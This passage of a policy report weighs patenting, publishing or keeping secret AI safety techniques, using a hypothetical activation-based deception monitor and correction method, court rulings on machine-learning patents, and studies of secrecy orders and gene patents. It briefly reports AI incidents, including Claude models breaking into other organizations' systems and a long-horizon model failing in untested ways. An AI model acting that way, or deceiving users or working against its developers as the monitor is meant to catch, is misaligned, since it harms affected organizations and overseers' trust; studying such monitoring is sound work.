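A federal grant doesn't require the university to patent the monitor, but the university must still report the invention. The report must say whether the team has published or submitted a paper. If a journal or conference later accepts a paper, the university must promptly tell the agency.

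If the university declines title, the agency could undo the team's plan by filing its own application within the grace period and, under certain conditions, licensing the patent exclusively. The agency is unlikely to do this for a technique that everyone can already read about, but the university can ask it early on to confirm in writing that it won't seek a patent. The team members should also agree that none of them will file if the agency leaves the rights to them. If nobody files a US application within a year of the paper's publication, the paper prevents everyone, including the government, from patenting what it describes.

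### Improvements and control over users

Anyone can patent an improvement to a published method. OpenAI's patent filing on deliberative alignment may be an example, since it came after Anthropic published constitutional training, a related method. Companies outside the AI industry also file for patents in this area. PatSnap, a patent data firm, searched for patents on human feedback and found at least eight filings by the Royal Bank of Canada from 2019 to 2025, though such searches may also pick up patents that have little to do with safety.

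Developers can still use constitutional training itself, and Anthropic's paper limits what OpenAI can claim. Listing likely improvements in the original paper reduces the danger that the free version becomes obsolete, and a funder can reduce it further by paying the team to keep updating and publishing the method. Neither measure helps if someone else first invents an improvement that the team didn't foresee. The university would need the share-alike patent license for that case.

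Publication also leaves the university with no legal way to impose conditions on users, such as a ban on training models to lie undetected, though even a patent owner would struggle to enforce such a ban inside a company's laboratory. But if nobody else filed for a patent earlier, the method has no owner, and a regulator can require developers to use it without a dispute like the one over SawStop.

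### Rivals and capabilities

Training from human feedback is the best evidence that published safety research can make AI more powerful. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made AI systems more helpful to users. It helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, and the resulting investment paid for much more powerful models.

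Guest and colleagues describe another danger, which they call the "bad principal problem". A technique that makes an AI system do what its developer intends is harmful if the developer intends harm. A paper on making AI agents reliable would help a dictator who wanted to use them to track down dissidents.

A patent would not have prevented a rival from obtaining either technique. Only secrecy could do that, and only until someone else worked out the method. For the bad principal problem, Guest and colleagues recommend keeping malicious developers away from large computing clusters and limiting the release of the most powerful models. These measures make more sense than hiding a training method that a competent team could rediscover, though a university has much less influence over them than over its own publications.

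The case for publishing also depends on the technique. Delaney and colleagues see little problem with publishing research on the inner workings of models, but they think some research on resisting attacks is safer to withhold.

### What companies share in return

Another objection is that universities will give their methods away while companies keep theirs as trade secrets. PatentVest thinks OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps the rest secret. Competitors can see a new chatbot button, but not a training procedure or a monitor on a company's own servers, so under this rule most safety techniques would stay secret.

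Companies also have reasons to publish. Calvin and Leung describe how Apple, long known for secrecy, struggled to recruit leading AI researchers until it let them publish. In 2017 it started a machine learning journal and allowed its staff to present their work at major conferences. Delaney and colleagues add that safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful. But publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments, and writing a paper takes time.

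The companies' published papers fit these incentives fairly well. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways to use human feedback, which also makes products more helpful, and 24% were on interpretability. None was on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. The count leaves out unpublished research, so it can't show whether the companies neglected a subject or studied it without publishing the results.

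In 2026 the companies are still sharing some valuable work. In March, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) described a Google DeepMind method that needs far less human feedback. The method updates the model as each new judgment arrives and accounts for the system's remaining uncertainty. Google DeepMind published it even though it could save a competitor money.

Companies also publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone copy the text, and OpenAI uses the same terms for its own rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic uses the document to generate training data, such as simulated conversations in which the rules apply. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that models need to understand the reasons for the rules to use good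 judgment in new situations. But CC0 waives copyright and expressly does not waive patent rights. A developer could copy OpenAI's rules word for word and still need permission to train a model on them with a method that OpenAI had patented.

Some companies report their failures as well. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model trained to work on long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. Outside researchers can learn from such reports what to work on, even if the reports leave out the details of the fix.

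Patenting university research would probably not make companies more open. A company that used the monitor without a license would have a new reason to hide that use, since a paper about its safeguards could be evidence of infringement. If the method is free to use, the company can discuss it without that risk.

Companies' incentives are weakest in the areas where public money could add most. Delaney and colleagues expected that, without outside support, progress would be slow on risks from interactions between AI systems, on building systems that are safe by design, and on creating small examples of deceptive AI to study. Few companies are likely to offer a university much for exclusive rights to such work, so the university gives up little income by publishing it without a patent.

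## Can a patent on a safety method be obtained and enforced?

A university that publishes its deception monitor without patenting it may not give up much. A patent would help the university keep the monitor open or restrict its use only if an examiner granted it, a judge upheld it, and the university could identify infringers and win a useful remedy before the method went out of date.

### The Alice test

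US law allows patents on new and useful processes and machines, but the Supreme Court excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The exclusion of abstract ideas causes most of the trouble for software. The current test comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice Corporation had patented a way of using a computer as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither side risked paying when the other couldn't. The Court held that using a go-between was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

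Under *Alice*, a court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If so, it asks whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than a claim on the idea itself. For software, eligibility depends largely on whether the claim improves how computers work or only uses a computer as a tool. An eligible claim must still be new and not obvious.

### How the courts treat machine learning

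The Federal Circuit first applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* in April 2025. Recentive had patents on scheduling live events and on choosing which games to show on which television stations. One claim covered training a model on data from past events, using it to produce a schedule, and updating the schedule when conditions such as ticket prices changed. The patents allowed for "any suitable" machine learning technique, and Recentive conceded that it had not improved machine learning itself. The court held that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not patentable. It also held that repeated training on selected data doesn't make such a claim patentable, because all machine learning works that way.

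In its *Corrected Combined Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2025), Recentive Analytics argued that the judges had confused eligibility with novelty. The Supreme Court said in 1981 that the newness of a process does not affect whether it is the kind of thing patents cover, yet the new rule depends on whether a model is already "established". The objection is reasonable because a new use for a known tool can be a real invention. But the Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in December 2025, according to the Court's docket in *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the Court turned away two more petitions about software patents on November 16, 2026.

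In July 2026, the Federal Circuit ruled on a claim even closer to the deception monitor. The claim in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* (2026) covered checking photographs of a patient's teeth. A neural network analyzed each photograph, the system compared the result with a set value, and the patient received a message about whether to take another picture. The court held that this was an abstract idea, even with a requirement to train the network on more than 1,000 labeled images. The monitor follows almost the same steps, with activations in place of photographs and a warning in place of the message.

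The decision is not binding precedent, and Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* stresses that the ruling does not bar machine learning patents in general. The firm recommends following *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit upheld claims on animating a character's lips. Those claims set out specific rules that worked differently from the judgments human animators had made.

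Other 2026 rulings on patent eligibility were mixed. In July the Federal Circuit revived part of a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*). In September it held claims on calculating profitability ineligible, reversing a lower court that had upheld them (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*).

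### *Ex parte Desjardins*

The patent office has become more open to AI patents. Its leading decision, *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), concerned a DeepMind application on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at one task when it learns another. DeepMind's method measures how much each parameter matters to the first task, then protects the important ones while the network learns the second.

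The patent office's appeal board had rejected the claims as mathematics. In September 2025 a panel including the office's director, John Squires, overturned that rejection because the method improved how the model itself worked. The office made the decision binding on its examiners in November. In December Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, told examiners how to apply it. The application must explain the improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognize it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it.

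*Desjardins* doesn't contradict *Recentive*, which left room for claims that improve machine learning itself. But *Desjardins* binds only the patent office, so a judge can still strike down a patent that an examiner granted under it. The eligibility ruling also did not get DeepMind its patent. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* reports that the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, which covered every pending claim, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries November 12, 2025* (2025).

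### Two claims for the deception monitor

The university's lawyers might first write a claim on a method of detecting deception with these steps:

1. Record a language model's activations while it answers a question.
2. Score the activations with a classifier trained on honest and misleading answers.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. Flag the answer if the score is above the threshold.

This claim would be valuable because it covers nearly every monitor of this type, but it would probably fail in court. Like the claim in *Dental Monitoring*, it describes collecting information, analyzing it with a standard tool and reporting the result.

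The university has some good arguments. Its monitor does more than speed up a human task, because nobody can read deception from millions of activations, whereas orthodontists can judge the fit of an aligner by eye. The university could also cite the court decisions listed in Kim's memo that upheld claims on virus scanning and on detecting suspicious activity in a computer network, and say that its monitor protects an AI system in the same way. A court would probably reply that those claims described particular technical solutions, while this one would cover any classifier trained in any way.

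Now suppose the team has also found a way to correct an answer while the model is writing it. A claim on a method of operating a language model could have these steps:

1. Store a pattern, calculated as the average difference between one layer's activations when the model misleads and when it answers the same questions honestly.
2. Measure how strongly the pattern appears in that layer as the model writes each word of a new answer.
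3. If the measurement stays above a threshold for three words in a row, return the model to its state before the first of them.
4. Continue the answer from there, subtracting the pattern from that layer's activations.

This claim is likely to pass the eligibility test because it covers one specific way to change how the model runs. The application should report what the method achieves, for example that the model misleads users less often and doesn't have to restart each flagged answer.

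The claim might still fail for obviousness. Researchers have been changing models' behavior by adding to or subtracting from their activations since at least 2023, so the university would have to show that going back three words was not an obvious extra step. The claim is also much narrower than the first and would not cover a monitor that only raises a flag.

By the same reasoning, new training procedures have the best chance of passing because they change the model itself, while tests that score a model's answers to questions have the worst chance.

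### Inventions made with AI

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a natural person can be an inventor under US patent law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named an AI system as the sole inventor on two patent applications. The court did not decide whether a person can patent something they invented with AI's help.

The USPTO's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. AI may supply ideas, but a person must have conceived the invention, which requires "a particular solution to the problem at hand, not just a general goal". The guidance replaced a 2024 version that had applied the test for joint inventors to people working with AI. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law is the same and only the emphasis has changed, since the office now wants examiners to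 be more flexible.

Suppose the graduate student in the hypothetical example decides to compare honest and misleading answers, chooses which activations to record and has an AI agent write the code. The student is clearly the inventor. But suppose the student only asks the agent to find a way to detect deception, and the agent returns a finished classifier after 400 experiments. Because the agent found the solution, there may be no human inventor unless the student did something inventive with the result.

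An examiner would rarely notice, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The problem is more likely to surface in a lawsuit, when the accused company can demand the student's prompts and the agent's logs. The law firm Nixon Peabody expects many defendants to try this, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). It warns that the office's guidance does not bind courts and that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent. The firm advises owners to record what each person contributed to each claim.

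As AI agents do more of the research, more safety techniques may have no human inventor, and nobody could patent those. If a university publishes one, everyone can use it. A company could instead keep one as a trade secret, which doesn't require a human inventor. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues expect the *Recentive* decision to push companies toward secrecy too (*Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, 2025).

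### Finding out who uses the method

Infringement is harder to detect in a deception monitor than in a table saw, because the monitor runs on the developer's own servers and customers see only the answer. If the developer blocks an answer, a customer can't tell whether a classifier read the model's activations, a second model read the text, or the model itself refused. The use of a patented training method is even harder to detect, because many procedures could produce the same behavior.

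The university could start with system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A card might mention that the company monitors activations for signs of deception. Such a statement would be useful evidence for the broad claim above, but it would rarely show whether the system goes back three words and subtracts a pattern. Papers, patent applications and former employees might fill in some details.

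Outside auditors may see more, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements, and a company would be less willing to admit them if they reported infringement to patent owners. A regulator could require developers to disclose their methods, though it might have to keep commercial secrets confidential.

The best source of evidence is discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its staff. The university first needs enough evidence to file a plausible complaint. The Federal Circuit made this easier in *K-Tech v. Time Warner Cable* (2013), when it said that a defendant can't escape a complaint just by working in secret. But the company can ask the judge to dismiss the case because the patent covers an abstract idea. Recentive lost that way in 2023, before trial. So the broad claim, though easier to match to a system card, is the most likely to fail before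 the university sees any internal records.

### Designing around the claim

A competitor could try to avoid the narrow claim above by changing one step. For example, it could restart the whole answer instead of going back three words, or have a second model rewrite the flagged answer. A court can sometimes extend a claim to cover trivial changes, such as waiting for four words instead of three, but it will usually refuse if the owner added that detail to get the patent approved.

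AI agents make it easier to design around a patent, because a developer can have them test many alternatives at once. If the substitute works as well as the patented method, the public loses nothing, though the developer has spent time avoiding the patent that it could have spent improving the safeguard. The danger is that a substitute may avoid infringement but miss more deceptions than the patented method.

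The developer can also move some of the work abroad. A US method patent is normally infringed only by someone who carries out every step in the United States. Few developers would avoid a patent on a monitor this way, because sending activations overseas to score each answer would be slow and expensive. Training is easier to move. The law forbids importing a product made abroad by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit has read "product" to mean a physical article. A developer could therefore probably train a model in another country with the patented method and send the weights to the United States over the internet.

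### Money or an injunction

Even an owner who proves infringement may not be able to stop it. Until 2006, the Federal Circuit ordered infringers to stop in almost every case. That changed with *eBay v. MercExchange*, in which a small company with patents on online sales sued eBay over its fixed-price "Buy It Now" feature and won at trial. The Supreme Court held that an owner who wants an injunction has to show four things:

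- It has suffered harm that can't be repaired.
- Money would not be adequate compensation.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favors an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Patent owners who don't make products themselves now often receive money instead of an injunction, because a royalty gives them what they wanted from the patent. The Supreme Court said that some of these owners, such as university researchers who prefer to license their inventions, might still qualify for an injunction. In 2007 a Texas court granted one to CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, over a patent on wireless networking, though an appeals court later sent part of the case back.

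A court would probably not order a developer to turn off a deception monitor that is protecting the public, but it might well order a developer to stop using the method to train a model to lie, because the public interest would then favor the university and no royalty would make up for the harm. The forum proposals to slow AI with patents would be much harder to carry out, because their purpose is to obtain injunctions against useful technology. Section 1498 rules out an injunction when the government or its contractors use the invention.

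Damages may not be large either. Courts usually base a royalty on what the two sides would have agreed to before the infringement began. A university that offers the monitor free to everyone else would find it hard to justify a high royalty.

### The wait for a patent

In fiscal year 2024, the average applicant waited about 20 months for an examiner's first response and about 26 months for a final decision, according to the patent office. Hard cases take far longer. DeepMind filed the *Desjardins* application in January 2019, according to Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI-Related Inventions*, and waited more than six and a half years to learn that its claims were eligible. Its researchers had published a paper on the method in 2017.

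The university in the example filed a provisional application in May 2027. Its federal grant requires it to file the full application within ten months, by March 2028, instead of the usual twelve. With an average wait, it would receive a patent in May 2030. If it sued at once and the case moved as fast as *Dental Monitoring*, which began in November 2022 and reached an appeal ruling in July 2026, the university would have an appeal ruling in January 2034, six years and eight months after its first filing. It might still have no decision on infringement, since the *Dental Monitoring* ruling dealt only with whether the claims were eligible for patenting.

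A safety technique may be obsolete in a year or two. For a few thousand dollars, the university can request prioritized examination, which aims for a final decision within 12 months. If it filed the full application immediately, it could have a patent by the middle of 2028. Prioritized examination would speed up the grant of the patent but not the lawsuit to enforce it.

A patent granted late can still be worth something, because its owner can claim damages for up to six years of past infringement, even if the developer has since moved to another method. A basic technique may also remain in use long after the models it was first used on, as training from human feedback has. But damages awarded in 2034 do little to control how developers use a monitor in 2028.

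### Which patenting strategy suffers more

Losing the patent would hurt a university that wants to restrict use of the monitor more than one that wants it open. If a court rules that the monitor is an abstract idea, or that no human invented it, every developer can use the published method for any purpose. The university could then limit misuse only through contracts that developers have already signed, some of which may be hard to enforce. A university that wanted the monitor open would still get most of what it wanted, though it could no longer make companies share their improvements. Restrictions also give developers a reason to challenge the patent that most would not have under a free license.

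Weak detection also matters more for some license terms than for others. If a monitor is free to use, the university doesn't need to know who is using it. It does need to know when a user patents an improvement or sues another user, but patent applications normally become public and lawsuits almost always do. To enforce a restriction on use, the university has to detect misuse inside a company, and an audit clause helps only with developers that have accepted the license.

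Few developers would bother to design around a patented method that a university lets them use for free. But a company that wants to keep its improvements to itself could design around the original monitor to escape the duty to share them, just as another developer could do so to escape an audit. Foreign developers can ignore either condition as long as they run the method abroad.

*eBay* also weakens use restrictions more than it weakens the open license. A university that forbids a use wants the developer to stop, but a court that awards only a royalty in effect lets the developer continue for a fee. The open license already uses a royalty as its penalty, so it loses little. However, an injunction against training deceptive models would be easier to defend than most, so a narrow restriction on clearly harmful uses could hold up better in court than a broad one on capabilities.

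The delay in getting a patent matters most if the university wants to restrict use. It can promise free access on the day it publishes, and developers can rely on that promise years before any patent issues. But it can't sue anyone for breaking a restriction until it has the patent. Before then, it would have to get developers to sign a contract limiting use, in exchange for something they can't get from the paper, such as its labeled recordings or help installing the monitor. That contract would work just as well if the university never applied for a patent.

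## Do exclusive rights and secrecy slow the spread of techniques?

Developers who fear a lawsuit may avoid a patented method even if the patent would probably fail in court, and a secrecy order can stop them from learning that the method exists. Economists have measured both effects for other technologies, including radar, computers and gene tests. They found that secrecy substantially reduced later work, while exclusive rights did so in some fields and had little effect in others. None of the studies below covers AI safety techniques, so any lesson for AI is by analogy.

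Most studies of this question count patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents on related inventions, so an idea that many inventors build on collects many citations. These counts measure how often a technique leads to new patented inventions, but not how widely it is used. A hundred companies could run a university's patented deception monitor without patenting an improvement, and its citation count would stay at zero.

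### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US patent office put more than 11,000 applications under secrecy orders, about one in 25 filed. It lifted most of the remaining orders on November 30, 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to measure the harm secrecy had done.

Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then checked whether the gap between them depended on the filing date, because earlier applications could stay secret longer. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the summer of 1945 was released within months. The first comparison alone would mislead, because officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field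 and year.

Secrecy did slow the spread of techniques, at least for inventors outside the government's wartime research program. Measured this way, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. The missing citations would have come mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors cited both groups about equally, so the ideas were not permanently forgotten, but a generation of follow-on inventions seems to have been lost. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross also counted how often later patent titles used new words from secret patents, and found a similar pattern.

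He found no such loss for the government's own research contractors, possibly because they could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If that is the reason, an order that let selected AI developers use the monitor would do much less damage than one that forbade all disclosure.

The orders also reduced later patenting. In the first five years after the war, a company whose applications in a field were all secret became about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field, compared with a company that had almost no secret applications there. The drop was largest among small companies. Gross thinks they more likely gave up the research than only stopped applying for patents.

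Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

Secrecy appears to have kept the inventions out of public view. New words from secret patents spread no faster than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped in both patents and books. However, this evidence covers only what people published, not what enemy laboratories had worked out for themselves. Radar was among the fields with the highest share of secret applications, yet Britain, Germany and several other countries had each developed it in the 1930s, largely independently.

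### Secrecy orders since the 1980s

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) looks at the older, public patents that secret patents cited. It starts with 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. If the deception monitor built on a public patent for reading activations, for example, keeping the monitor secret should mean that fewer people build on the older patent, because they can't see what the idea could lead to.

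The study matched each older patent that had a secret follow-up with others from the same field and year that had the same number of citations up to that point, but whose follow-up was not secret. The main comparison covered 505 patents affected by secrecy orders lasting at least three years and 1,244 matched patents. The affected patents received about 40% fewer citations while the orders were in force, and the gap remained five years after the secret patents came out. With a different statistical model, the estimated drop was 29%.

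Two checks make the result more convincing. Orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect, which makes sense because the patent office then kept every application confidential until it granted the patent. Citations also fell among companies that did no research for the Defense Department. Those companies had little reason to hide their inventions from the government, so the drop probably reflects fewer inventions and not just fewer patent applications.

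The effect depended heavily on distance. Citations from inventors within 500 kilometers did not fall significantly, while those from more than 1,000 kilometers away fell sharply. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that nearby inventors already share much of the relevant knowledge, whereas distant ones rely more on documents.

They excluded foreign citations from their count, and Gross did not measure what foreign laboratories learned either. There is fairly good evidence that secrecy orders slow American inventors, but these studies do not show how much the orders slow the rivals they are meant to stop.

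### Celera's genes and gene patents

Exclusive rights can reduce later research even when they last only a year or two. In 2001 the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project each published a draft of the human genome. At the time, 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, were available only from Celera. The public project sequenced them all by 2003, but until then Celera controlled them by contract. Academics could use the data free for noncommercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a license.

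Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed these genes until 2009. By then scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. This was partly because the public project had targeted the most promising genes first. After allowing for that, Williams estimated that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

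Williams's cleanest test compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and scientists had shown similar interest in both groups beforehand. The extra year of exclusivity left scientists' knowledge of the second group's effects roughly a year behind, and it had not caught up by the end of the study, even though everyone had known the data would soon be free. Williams does not conclude that the public would have been better off without Celera, since competition from the company may have made the public project work faster.

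Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes from successful and unsuccessful patent applications. They found that the patented genes had already looked more valuable before being patented. After correcting for this, they found that patents had on average no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

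A likely reason for the difference is that a patent application publishes the gene's sequence, and academics can usually use it without being sued, whereas Celera made people accept its terms before they could see the data. This suggests that a monitor would spread more easily if a university patented it and published it in full than if a company offered it only under contract.

### Patents that courts struck down

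When a court strikes down a patent, anyone can use the invention, and a rise in citations afterwards suggests that the patent had been holding people back. But the patents courts strike down may differ from those they uphold. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, solved this problem by using the fact that a computer at the Federal Circuit assigns three judges to each case at random. Individual judges voted against the patent in anywhere from 24% to 76% of cases, so whether a patent survived depended partly on which judges were assigned.

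A study of 1,357 patent decisions from 1983 to 2008 found that when a patent was invalidated, later citations to it from other owners rose by about 50% on average, but the effect varied widely by field.

| Field | Estimated change in citations after a court struck down the patent |
|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | +320% |
| Electronics | +203% |
| Computers and communications | +178% |
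| Drugs, chemicals and mechanical technology | No clear effect |

The percentages are rough because Galasso and Schankerman calculated them from how complex each field's products were and how many companies shared its patents. When they analyzed each field separately, they still found large effects in computers and medical instruments but no significant effect in electronics. The patents were also unusually valuable, since few owners go as far as an appeals court over a patent that nobody wants to use.

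Striking down a patent increased citations to it only when the patent belonged to a large owner, and the increase came mainly from small companies starting to build on it. In fields where the biggest owners held a larger share of the patents, striking one down made no clear difference. Citations took more than two years to rise.

Galasso and Schankerman attribute this to failed negotiations. Suppose a developer could adapt the monitor to a new kind of model for $2 million. The result would be worth either $3 million or $10 million to the developer, and only the developer knows which. The developer can accept a license fee of $1 million in either case, but a fee of $8 million only if the result is worth $10 million. A patent owner who thinks the two values are equally likely expects to earn $4 million from the higher fee, so it asks for $8 million, and half the time the developer gives up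 on an adaptation that was worth making.

A patent can also help in their model. If several developers could make the same adaptation but only one can profit from it, each may hold back for fear that another will finish first. A patent owner can remove that fear by licensing only one of them. This is the theoretical version of the argument for exclusive licenses under the Bayh-Dole Act, and it applies only if the adaptation is expensive enough that a developer who finished second would lose a significant investment.

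### Opening patents by order or agreement

Some owners have had to open their patents, and others have agreed to. In the late 1990s DuPont reached agreements with NIH that made certain genetically engineered mice much easier for academics to use. Fiona Murray and her co-authors compared papers about these mice with papers about mice that the agreements did not affect. Williams reports that citations to papers about the DuPont mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others. Murray's team also found evidence that exclusive rights had made the experiments less varied. That could matter for safety research, where nobody yet knows which approach will work on more capable models.

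During the First World War, the US government seized German-owned patents and licensed many of them to American companies. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors went on to patent more in the areas of chemistry that the licenses covered than in neighboring areas, but the gain took years to appear. The licenses gave the companies immediate permission to use the patents, but they still had to learn how to do the chemistry. A rival that obtained a license to the monitor through march-in would have a similar but smaller problem, since training a classifier is much easier than running a dye factory.

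In 1956 the Bell telephone company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. Martin Watzinger and his co-authors found that other companies, especially young and small ones, then built on Bell's inventions more often, except in telephone equipment. Access to the patents was not enough there because Bell still dominated the market and bought from its own subsidiary, which left competitors with few customers.

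### Do the findings apply to AI safety techniques?

Of the fields in these studies, computers are the closest match to a deception monitor, and patents on computers blocked a lot of later work. But the market for the monitor is unusual because perhaps a dozen companies train the most advanced models, and all of them have lawyers who negotiate licenses. A university could probably license the monitor to all of them if it wanted to, and failed negotiations would be a smaller problem than they were for the small companies in Galasso and Schankerman's sample.

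Their finding on concentrated fields seems to support this. But on average, the four largest patent owners in a field held only about 7% of its recent patents. Even the fields classed as concentrated usually had many owners, so the result is weak evidence about a market with a handful of dominant developers.

If the AI company buys an exclusive license to keep the monitor from its competitors, better negotiation over price won't help them get access, because the company would be refusing on purpose. The developers it excluded would also be the ones most able to use the monitor.

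Startups, academics and developers of free models are the most likely to lose out in any case. They can't easily pay lawyers, and in the court study it was small companies that began to build on an invention once the patent was gone. A license that was easy for Google to sign could still discourage a three-person nonprofit from adapting the monitor for open models. If such groups produce many of the improvements, the large developers would eventually lose out too.

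Citations took over two years to rise after a court struck down a patent, and a safety technique could be obsolete by then. The Celera study is more relevant here because it concerned rights that lasted only a year or two. If a monitor works on new models for 18 months and exclusive rights keep other developers from using it for the first 12, they lose two thirds of its useful life. A 20-year patent on that monitor would be no worse than a two-year one, because both would outlast it.

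The 40% drop that de Rassenfosse and colleagues found under secrecy is probably a poor forecast for AI. The inventors they studied worked in fields such as radar, explosives and optics, and learned of each other's work slowly. AI researchers at the leading companies change jobs often and follow the same discussions online, so many would hear at least the outline of a secret method. Access depends more on personal contacts than on location, so secrecy would do most harm to outsiders, including university teams that a public funder is trying to support.

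The studies measure whether people built something new, while the main concern with a safety technique is whether developers use it. They therefore cannot settle how much exclusive rights reduce adoption, which could fall by more than these figures suggest if the owner refuses licenses, or hardly at all if the owner gives them to everyone.

### What rivals learn from a patent

A published patent application may also spread a technique to people its owner would rather not help. How much readers learn from patents is disputed. According to a Cato Institute summary, some legal scholars doubt that they learn much, because applicants often write patents so that the key information is hard to extract. Many inventors also avoid reading patents, since a company that knew about a patent is more likely to be found to have infringed it willfully.

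The evidence suggests that people do learn from patents. Until the law changed in late 2000, the US patent office published inventions only when it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Publication after 18 months cut the period of secrecy by about two years, according to *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018). Research spending and patenting rose after the change, according to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed it, warning that it would discourage invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also cite a study of the regional patent libraries that opened between 1975 and 1997, which found that nearby inventors began to patent more.

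Foreign readers may learn more from a US patent than Americans do. The patent doesn't apply to a developer that runs its models only in China, so that developer's engineers have no legal reason to avoid reading it.

A company's patent applications also name the inventors, describe the problems they were trying to solve, and often mention alternatives they thought worth covering. An analyst who collected a laboratory's filings on AI agents could reasonably guess where it had trouble controlling the agents, and would have a list of people to recruit. The information would normally be at least 18 months old, which limits its value in a fast-moving field.

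Whether a patent reveals anything new depends on what the owner would otherwise have done. The university's team wants to publish the monitor anyway, so a foreign laboratory would learn about it from the paper long before the patent application appeared. A company that would have kept its monitor as a trade secret reveals much more by patenting it. The intelligence argument therefore gives companies good reason to be careful about patenting secret methods, but it is a weak reason to stop universities from patenting published ones.

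### When secrecy would buy useful time

Secrecy is meant to provide a head start, which is useful only if American developers install the monitor while it is still secret. Someone would have to tell them about it, and the wartime contractors' experience is encouraging on that point. But each company that learns the secret adds employees who could leak it and servers that a foreign government could break into.

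For secrecy to help, the rival must also need the technique. If it already has an equally good monitor, or doesn't care whether its models deceive people, keeping this one secret gains nothing. The harm from the rival having the technique must also be greater than the harm from its models being less safe without it. That is plausible for a method that would make military AI agents reliable, but less so for one that stops a chatbot from misleading its users.

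Finally, the secret has to last long enough to matter. Suppose ten outside teams are working on the same problem, and each would need five years on average to find the method. If they work independently and are equally likely to succeed in any month, the first will succeed after about six months on average. If that team publishes, the method is no longer secret. Six months of secrecy would be useful for a method that works for two years, unless the government took most of that time to decide whom to tell.

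AI shortens that period, but the number of capable competitors matters as much as the speed of each one. If AI tools let all ten teams work three times as fast, the average falls to two months. If discovering the technique requires an advanced model that only one rival can access, the period would be much longer. A single team that would otherwise take five years would still need about 20 months with the same speed-up.

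Real cases vary about as widely. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, found essentially the RSA encryption method, and the agency kept it secret. A team at MIT independently developed it four years later. Two teams published versions of sparse autoencoders for language models within about a month of each other. The ideas and tools were already public, so keeping one team's version secret would have achieved almost nothing.

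The deception monitor looks more like the second case. The ingredients are public, and an AI agent can measure how well each of its own attempts works, so it could run hundreds of variations without waiting for a person to judge them. Any technique that can be scored automatically is likely to be hard to keep secret, because a rival that heard only that it worked would know the search was worth running.

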